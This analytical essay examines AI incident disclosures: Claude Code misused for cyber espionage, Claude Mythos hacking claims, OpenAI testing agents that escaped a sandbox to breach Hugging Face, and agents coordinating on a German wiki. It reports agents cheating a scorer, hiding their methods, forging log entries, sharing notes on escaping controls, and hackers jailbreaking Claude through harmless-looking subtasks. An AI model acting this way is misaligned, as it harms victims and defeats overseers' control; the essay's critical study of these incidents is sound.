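On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a group of hackers, whom it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese government, from using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. They told Claude they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests, and they divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, at perhaps four to six points in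 each attack.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work but did not say how it measured that work. In its two worked examples, Claude works for one to six hours and a person reviews the results for 2 to 20 minutes, which would put the human share of the time at about 3 to 5%. Both figures could be right, because people also had to build the software that directed Claude, but a reader cannot reconstruct the 80 to 90%. The day after publishing the announcement, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack to thousands of requests, often several per second.

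Security researchers complained most about missing evidence. A report on an intrusion usually lists indicators of compromise, traces such as the attacker's tools and computer addresses, so that other organisations can search for them in their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic published none, so defenders could not check whether the same hackers had attacked them. One consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

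The Stack notes that the security company Volexity had published such traces a month earlier, in a report on another group that it believed was using language models in its attacks. Volexity also gave its reasons for suspecting AI, such as the group's pace and nonsensical decisions. Anthropic said that it had notified affected organisations where appropriate and shared information with the authorities, so the known victims may have received better evidence than the public did.

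Other critics doubted the story itself. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, refused to believe that hackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. This objection is weaker than the one about missing evidence, because Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a secret discovery. One expert told Live Science that such details seemed credible. Another, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen, thought the attack was probably a hybrid, with AI working under human direction.

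These admissions make the account more credible, much as Boyle's reports of failed experiments did for his. But Anthropic is still the only source for the number of successful intrusions, the AI's share of the work and the link to China. SC Media reasonably observed that victims and governments may need time to finish their own investigations before confirming anything. A later threat report from Anthropic (2026) described more AI-assisted campaigns, including one by a state espionage operator. It makes the first report more plausible but does not corroborate it, because it comes from the same company.

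Anthropic had banned the hackers' accounts before the campaign became public, so the publicity mainly served to warn other organisations. Without indicators, they could do little with the warning except improve their general security.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Fortune reported on Anthropic's next major model before the company announced it. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. They included a draft blog post that described a model called Claude Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had each found and reviewed the material. Fortune told Anthropic about the leak on 26 March 2026.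 The company then closed the store, blamed human error, and confirmed that it was testing a new model.

The draft showed what Anthropic planned to tell the public, but it could not show that the claims were correct. It already described a cautious release, starting with organisations defending their own software, so the leak probably brought the news forward by twelve days without changing the plan. Anthropic probably did not stage the leak for publicity, since the exposed files included one about an employee's parental leave.

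On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and promised them up to $100 million in free use. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

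Some of the evidence was public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explained in detail a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's maintainers had already repaired that flaw, but more than 99% of the flaws found were still unrepaired, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding the details made some claims hard to verify.

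Anthropic dealt with part of the problem by publishing hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from documents. Even a tiny change to a document produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. Anthropic promised to publish each document after the disclosure process, within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then compute the hash again and confirm that the company had the document in April and has not altered it since. The method cannot show that a flaw is serious, or that Anthropic has thousands more.

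Anthropic extrapolated the total from a sample. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of them. But Anthropic normally sent the flaws it considered most severe for human review, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest.

Critics pointed out that they could examine little of this. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card gave no count of the newly discovered flaws. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety expert, told Mashable that Anthropic presented withholding the model from the public as a public service, when doing so also kept experts from validating the claims. Contracts can add to the difficulty, since agreements OpenAI has published treat anything an unreleased model writes as confidential.

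Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that the improvement was ordinary. Mythos scored 83.1% on a security benchmark, against 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6. That gain of about 16 percentage points cut the failure rate by about half. Other tests showed a much larger difference. When Carlini and colleagues had the models try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos succeeded 181 times.

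The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

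With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute also warned that its simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The results supported Anthropic's claims about hacking ability, but the institute had not checked the thousands of flaws in real software. The software developer Willison (2026) nonetheless wrote, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, that the results backed up Anthropic's claims about identifying vulnerabilities.

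In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on the first simulation is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the newer one about 18% of the time.

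The research group Epoch AI then collected all the public evidence it could find. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Some people had argued that Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had caused no catastrophe when it went on sale. Epoch AI explained that some of the comparisons behind this argument used an early internal version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

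The benchmarks mostly measured whether a model could exploit a flaw, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. A test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this doubt. Earlier AI tools had already examined curl's code, and Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos had done better than the older tools.

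Anthropic was therefore right about the more dangerous ability, turning a flaw into an attack. It was probably also right about the number of flaws found, but less clearly right about how much of the increase came from the new model. Giving defenders early access very likely got many flaws repaired sooner. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

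Rumours about the model spread much faster than these results. One viral claim was that the National Security Agency had confirmed a breach by Mythos. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* traced it to Senator Mark Warner, who had repeated a general's account of a drill on government networks. No outsider had broken in, and the agency had not issued a statement confirming a breach.

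### The attack on HAWK

Experts could check another of Anthropic's results much more easily. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reported that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was meant to prevent forgery even by a quantum computer. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find it.

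Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. Halving a strength of 128 bits would therefore reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a drop of far more than half. Experts could verify the attack without access to Mythos, just as they could verify the proofs from OpenAI's unreleased model without access to that model. HAWK's designers had the knowledge and a strong reason to refute a false claim, but PostQuantum.com reported that they withdrew the scheme the next day. Their withdrawal is better corroboration than praise from one of Anthropic's partners would have been.

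Nobody had deployed HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack without endangering anyone. It could not safely publish unpatched flaws in operating systems that people were using. Some of the secrecy around Mythos was therefore justified, even if it also suited the company.

### Advertising and candour

Commentators have long suspected AI companies of advertising their products by warning about their dangers. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, described Anthropic's method as "scare, hype, release" and traced it to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, because some of the people responsible for that release later founded Anthropic. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, observed that none of the company's alarming disclosures had ruined its reputation. The espionage report even implied that Chinese hackers preferred Claude to Chinese models.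 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate openly available models out of existence. Meta had published such models, so it had its own interest in how they were regulated.

This argument can hold even if nobody is lying. When a company warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking, customers and investors can infer that the model is also very good at programming. If no disaster follows, the company can credit its own caution, so the warning is hard to disprove. The timing in 2026 added to the suspicion. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public on 9 June, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares on the stock market. However, Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted people to use such models safely, once it had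 better safeguards, so the release was not the reversal that Marcus's summary suggests.

Alarming claims can also lose a company money if they lead a government to restrict its products, which makes them risky as advertising. On 12 June, according to IBTimes UK, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and the company took the models offline. Lawfare later reported that they did not return to the market until 1 July.

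*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) gave the best argument for welcoming such disclosures. Anthropic chose to run the blackmail test and publish the result, and many people responded by distrusting the company. Other companies could conclude that it was safer to publish less. They already had some freedom to do so, since OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and Google had published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. If readers treat every disclosure as either a scandal or a publicity stunt, a company that looks for problems will do worse than one that doesn't.

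*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines a company that keeps such a finding to itself. Its researchers discover signs that their most advanced model is working against them, and the public learns of this only when an insider leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. The outcry leads the government to set up a committee to oversee the company. The scenario is a fictional forecast, so it isn't evidence that a real leak would have this effect, but it illustrates how much the public would depend on one employee's courage if companies stopped publishing bad news.

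Both arguments can be correct, because a company's motive does not determine whether its claim is true. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, said the world had "no choice" but to take the threat from Mythos seriously. It also described how useful the awe around the model was to Anthropic's business. It makes sense to credit a company for the evidence it publishes, not for how frightening its announcement is. By that standard, the HAWK paper deserves much more credit than the espionage report.

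### Who pays for the reporting

News organisations have interests in this subject too. The *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post*, Vox Media and News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, have all sold OpenAI the right to use their articles. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. A publisher that licenses its articles to OpenAI may lose income if it angers the company, and one that is suing may benefit if the public thinks badly of the defendant.

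These ties have not prevented critical reporting. The *Financial Times* signed its agreement in April 2024 and published its article on OpenAI's shortened safety tests a year later. Vox Media announced its own agreement a week after Vox's second article on OpenAI's exit contracts. A subtler influence, such as on which stories a newsroom pursues, would be much harder to detect. Readers can take the ties into account if the publisher discloses them beside each article.

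Charities also pay for coverage of AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters and places them in newsrooms for several months. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times* had taken its fellows. The center's donors include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

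The dispute began after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the organisations in the story was the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the reporter's funding, and NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article. According to Tani, OpenAI did not object to the reporting itself.

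Cillian Crosson, the center's executive director, replied that the center keeps a strict barrier between its donors and its fellows' work and never directs coverage. Crosson also found it telling that OpenAI tried to discredit the reporting instead of responding to its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at several newsrooms confirmed to Tani that the fellows worked under the newsrooms' own editors.

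OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection from the start, because a donor to the reporter's fellowship was also a subject of the article. But the connection did not make the article false, and the organisations that had received the threats could confirm or deny them. Crosson's barrier addresses the charge that donors dictate stories, but only partly addresses the broader concern that donors who worry about AI can influence the news by paying for more reporters on the subject. However, technology companies have much more money, and the fellows have written critically about Anthropic, the company whose views are closest to the donors'.

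Tani thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, and disclosed that Semafor, which published the article, had briefly employed a Tarbell fellow. Tani also asked a leading expert on media ethics in nonprofits to comment, but the expert, who had ties to one of the organisations involved, declined.

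## The Hugging Face breach and the investigators inside OpenAI, July and August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI had to explain an incident that another company had already made public. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and of a research model that it did not intend to release. It ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Although nobody had told them to, agents got out of this environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and copied private code and data.

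The public account of the breach came from four sources, which outsiders can check against one another at several points. OpenAI and Hugging Face each published their findings. Reporters found insiders who described problems OpenAI had not yet mentioned, and three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices under agreed limits.

### How the account grew

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an autonomous AI agent. It learned only the following week that the agent was OpenAI's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

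OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies connected the breach to OpenAI's agents. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. This is good evidence for the attribution because each company collected its part separately.

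OpenAI would probably have discovered its link to the breach even if Hugging Face had said nothing, because it found the credentials while investigating its own alert. But Hugging Face's announcement made it hard for OpenAI to keep its part in the attack private. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

Fuller explanations came slowly. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions at a media event, saying the company was still investigating. Fortune (2026) reported that the next day, as AI executives called for details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. At the end of July Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original announcement, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* gives Hugging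 Face's count of more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

On 5 August OpenAI's researchers disclosed that agents had breached the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before they reached Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). The full report of 26 August dated the agents' first improvised messages to May, two months earlier than the events had appeared to begin when the disclosures started five weeks before.

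Other companies provided some of the missing details. On 28 July Akshat Bubna, the technology chief of the cloud company Modal Labs, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also hacked one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI's August report also covers this hack, but it does not name another service that the agents used, calling it only "Organization 1".

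Reuters had meanwhile talked to unnamed insiders and to Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, for a story that ran in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. It reported that at least a week had passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI realising that its agent was responsible. By then, Hugging Face had called the FBI. Three sources described earlier strange behaviour, including notes in which an agent explained how others could free themselves from OpenAI's controls. One source said that earlier tests of the models had produced cases in which monitoring systems were disconnected. Reuters said it could not establish whether these events were connected to the attack.

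An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. A month later, OpenAI's own report supported most of the story. The agents had been leaving each other notes since May and had reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI connected them to the attack on 20 July. Reuters may have been slightly wrong about when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. It gave a date of about 20 July, whereas OpenAI reports that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, though only as a customer concerned about its own data.

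The claim that monitoring was disconnected is still unconfirmed. OpenAI had programs that read agents' chains of thought and flagged bad behaviour, and it acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors did not run on the tests in question. That is a serious gap, but it is different from a person or an agent disconnecting a monitor that was already running. The single source for the claim may have meant either, or something else.

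### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July, and the three investigators started that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were on METR's staff. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked under a contract with METR.

The investigators had planned to stay for two days. In a first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then had them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them a much larger set. They could not force OpenAI to hand over anything, but they were going to publish an account of their work, which probably gave the company a reason to fill the gaps.

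The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close equivalents of questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents: what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, which models took part, and what instructions the agents had received. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

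That last question was fair, though it could have served to shift the blame. ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Impossible tasks clearly played a large part. But customers will also sometimes give agents impossible tasks by accident, so the result is not very reassuring.

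Under the agreement, Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. That left the wider pattern to others, including the outsiders who uncovered the German wiki incident in September. The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI set the dates as well, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' first messages in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems in the week after 13 July.

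METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It could use this access only for the investigation, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. In practice, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers where something was missing. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from those places. The investigators' private report had quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited direct quotations in the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented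 on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but the investigators could not use transcripts selected this way to determine how many agents had the chance to join in and did not.

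On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time from a search for any agent that had used the message board the agents had improvised to communicate. Some were already in the first set, and the two sets together came to about 1,300 transcripts, all with their chains of thought. The investigators also had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They could now count the agents that had seen the board as well as those that had joined the attack.

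The investigators still depended on OpenAI to hand over everything its search had found. To check whether it had, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. If OpenAI had left out an agent that posted often, some messages would have had no author in the set. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. But many of the transcripts had gaps, so they had only a little over 90% of that activity on record.

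This was a good test because the messages and the transcripts were separate records, although both came from OpenAI. But a sample of 100 gives only a rough figure. If the investigators had found the matching action for 91 messages, for example, the true share could have been anywhere from about 84% to 95%. The test also could not detect agents that only read the board, or that communicated elsewhere.

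One criticism in Kahn (2026), *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, is that OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. The investigators attribute part of the loss to resets of the agents' virtual machines, which wiped recent activity from the record. An unknown number of transcripts also appear to stop early. The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything, and the company attested that it had not.

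The agents were a less familiar threat to the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had falsified entries so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones because a successful forgery might be undetectable.

The investigators never got to use the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the test with different instructions or find out how often the same thing would happen.

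Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often millions of words or word fragments each, so three people could not read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The investigators list several faults in this analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, and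 it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. They checked what they could by hand, and say they are less sure of their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones. The most reliable findings are therefore those based on simple counts or on passages a person read. Accounts of what a particular agent was trying to do deserve more caution.

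### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, used the message board between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused, including one that called the attack clearly unethical, but refusals seem to have been uncommon, given the investigators' figure of over 90%.

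According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but their chains of thought show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Much of their later activity was a search for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

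OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, which the company calls a primary driver of the incident. It also describes the agents' efforts to get past the scorer, so the two reports agree on most of the facts. The difference in emphasis matters because breaking into another company to hide earlier cheating goes well beyond cheating by looking up an answer.

Many agents acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

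The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message board as the work of several AI "civilizations". Critics objected that this distracted from OpenAI's responsibility, while Kahn thought the metaphor helped ordinary readers understand what had happened. The metaphor may also be inaccurate, since the investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were, and OpenAI notes that they often got in each other's way.

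Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators could not find out why. Kahn reports that OpenAI had probably ended those agents' tests, on schedule or for some other reason, without realising what the agents were doing. If so, the attack was stopped partly by luck and partly by Hugging Face, which cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

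The investigation added a great deal to what the public knew, but it probably had little effect on OpenAI's first safety measures. The company had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July, four days before the investigators arrived, though it used their findings in its own analysis.

### The next invitation

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they were aware throughout that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

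They nonetheless stand by their substantive claims and their conclusions on the seven questions. They also credit OpenAI with letting them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answering their questions openly and supplying more data when asked. They think this set a strong precedent, though its value depends on whether other companies are willing to follow it.

The investigators deserve credit for admitting this, since few readers would have guessed how far such concerns had shaped the text, but they do not identify which passages changed. The counts are hard to soften, and the report's description of 700 agents attacking another company is unflattering to OpenAI. Concern about future access is more likely to have influenced how the report describes OpenAI's conduct, or which of two fair phrasings the investigators chose. They praise OpenAI's cooperation several times, and those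 passages warrant the most caution.

The scope protected OpenAI more than the wording did. Kahn asks why the investigators had so little time, and why they could not examine the earlier escape attempts or what happened after OpenAI discovered the attack. He quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who compared the arrangement to an aircraft maker limiting the investigation of a crash. The comparison is fair, except that official crash investigators do not need the manufacturer's invitation. If METR had insisted on examining OpenAI's safeguards, the company might have refused to let it in, and the public would have had only OpenAI's version of the agents' behaviour.

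The exclusion of OpenAI's planned fixes soon mattered. In September the company disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from getting onto the internet, and that it had missed other cases of unauthorised access. An outside review of the fixes in August might not have predicted this, but nobody independent had been in a position to do one.

### Warnings before the breach

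Much of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to agents using the board in an ExploitGym test, but advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the system that hosted the board. OpenAI repaired the system, and the repair incidentally wiped the board, but the leaders in charge of the response did not understand what the agents had been using it for. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new board.

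Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which Metz and Stone quoted in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The company's shorter summary, published the same day, uses "should have" instead of "could have".

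At the end of September the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the article, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

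The newspaper had seen messages containing the warnings, so the evidence for them does not depend on anyone's memory. The employees, who spoke anonymously, claimed that nothing changed. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". The article quotes no denial that the emails existed. The newspaper's publisher is suing OpenAI, as the article disclosed, but OpenAI itself conceded in its August report that the monitors were not running on these tests, which supports the substance of the employees' concern.

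The same article described complaints from outside security researchers. In July the firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, at first called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. This suggests that OpenAI sometimes responded poorly to warnings, though it does not show that the company ignored its own staff.

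OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In October it raised this figure to more than 30 hours, based on a replay of the incident. Both figures may overstate how good the monitors are, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident closely and used what it learned to make them better at catching this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the developers had not seen.

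Kahn doubts that such monitoring will work well, because the investigators found AI analysis of the same transcripts so unreliable. But a monitor has to notice only that something is wrong, which is easier than producing an accurate history of 1,200 agents, as the investigators needed GPT-5.6 Sol to do. The events of 27 June point to a different weakness, in how staff responded to alerts. They investigated one, found the message board and let the test continue. An earlier alarm in July would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on it.

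OpenAI now requires chains of thought to be monitored in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the employees' warnings had led to both rules in the spring, the breach would probably have been much smaller, and might not have happened.

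### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress wanted to know about the matters the investigators had agreed to leave out. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, wrote to OpenAI in the summer, and the company replied on 31 August.

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who had questioned Meta about its chatbot rules the year before, sent OpenAI a letter about a Senate subcommittee's inquiry into the breach. CNA carried a Reuters report on the letter. Hawley called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour. The charge fits OpenAI's account of the events of 27 June. He asked 16 questions and gave the company until 1 October to provide records of its policies and its handling of such incidents. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

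Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". This and the investigators' statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important without saying so can both be true, because the investigators were referring only to their own report and to what mattered to their conclusions on seven questions. For example, OpenAI had removed some information about how it trained and used the research model, and the report marks where. That information had little bearing on what the agents did in July, but it would matter a great deal to someone asking how OpenAI came to build a model that behaved this way, which was one of the excluded questions.

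Casar's correspondence with OpenAI shows that a voluntary answer can leave things out. On 29 October he and other House Democrats wrote to the company again, mainly about its dismissal of three safety researchers. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also complained that the company's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring. The lawmakers cited the *New York Times* for those warnings.

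## The German wiki incident, found from public records, September 2026

In late August, while OpenAI was answering questions from Congress about the Hugging Face breach, four researchers with no access to the company found another large group of its agents on the open web. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen saw that the agents had posted thousands of messages on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, where they passed each other answers to a test. The researchers published their report and data on 4 September. Reuters ran an article the same day with further claims from people inside OpenAI, and the company confirmed the next day that the agents were its own.

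### The search

Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* describes Slade Byrd and Kitts as Nightingale contractors. Larsen co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The group was looking for misbehaving agents, which can lead people to see misbehavior where there is none. But they published the agents' posts along with their interpretation, so anyone who doubted it could read what the agents had written.

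According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the people who found the incident tried several ways of searching the internet for AI agents after the Hugging Face breach. In one, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write to. Its list included early wikis, and they used a script to explore each kind of site it suggested.

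DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Agents first wrote to it on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and began removing their pages, but posting increased sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The posting stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July. The researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild the pages the moderator had deleted.

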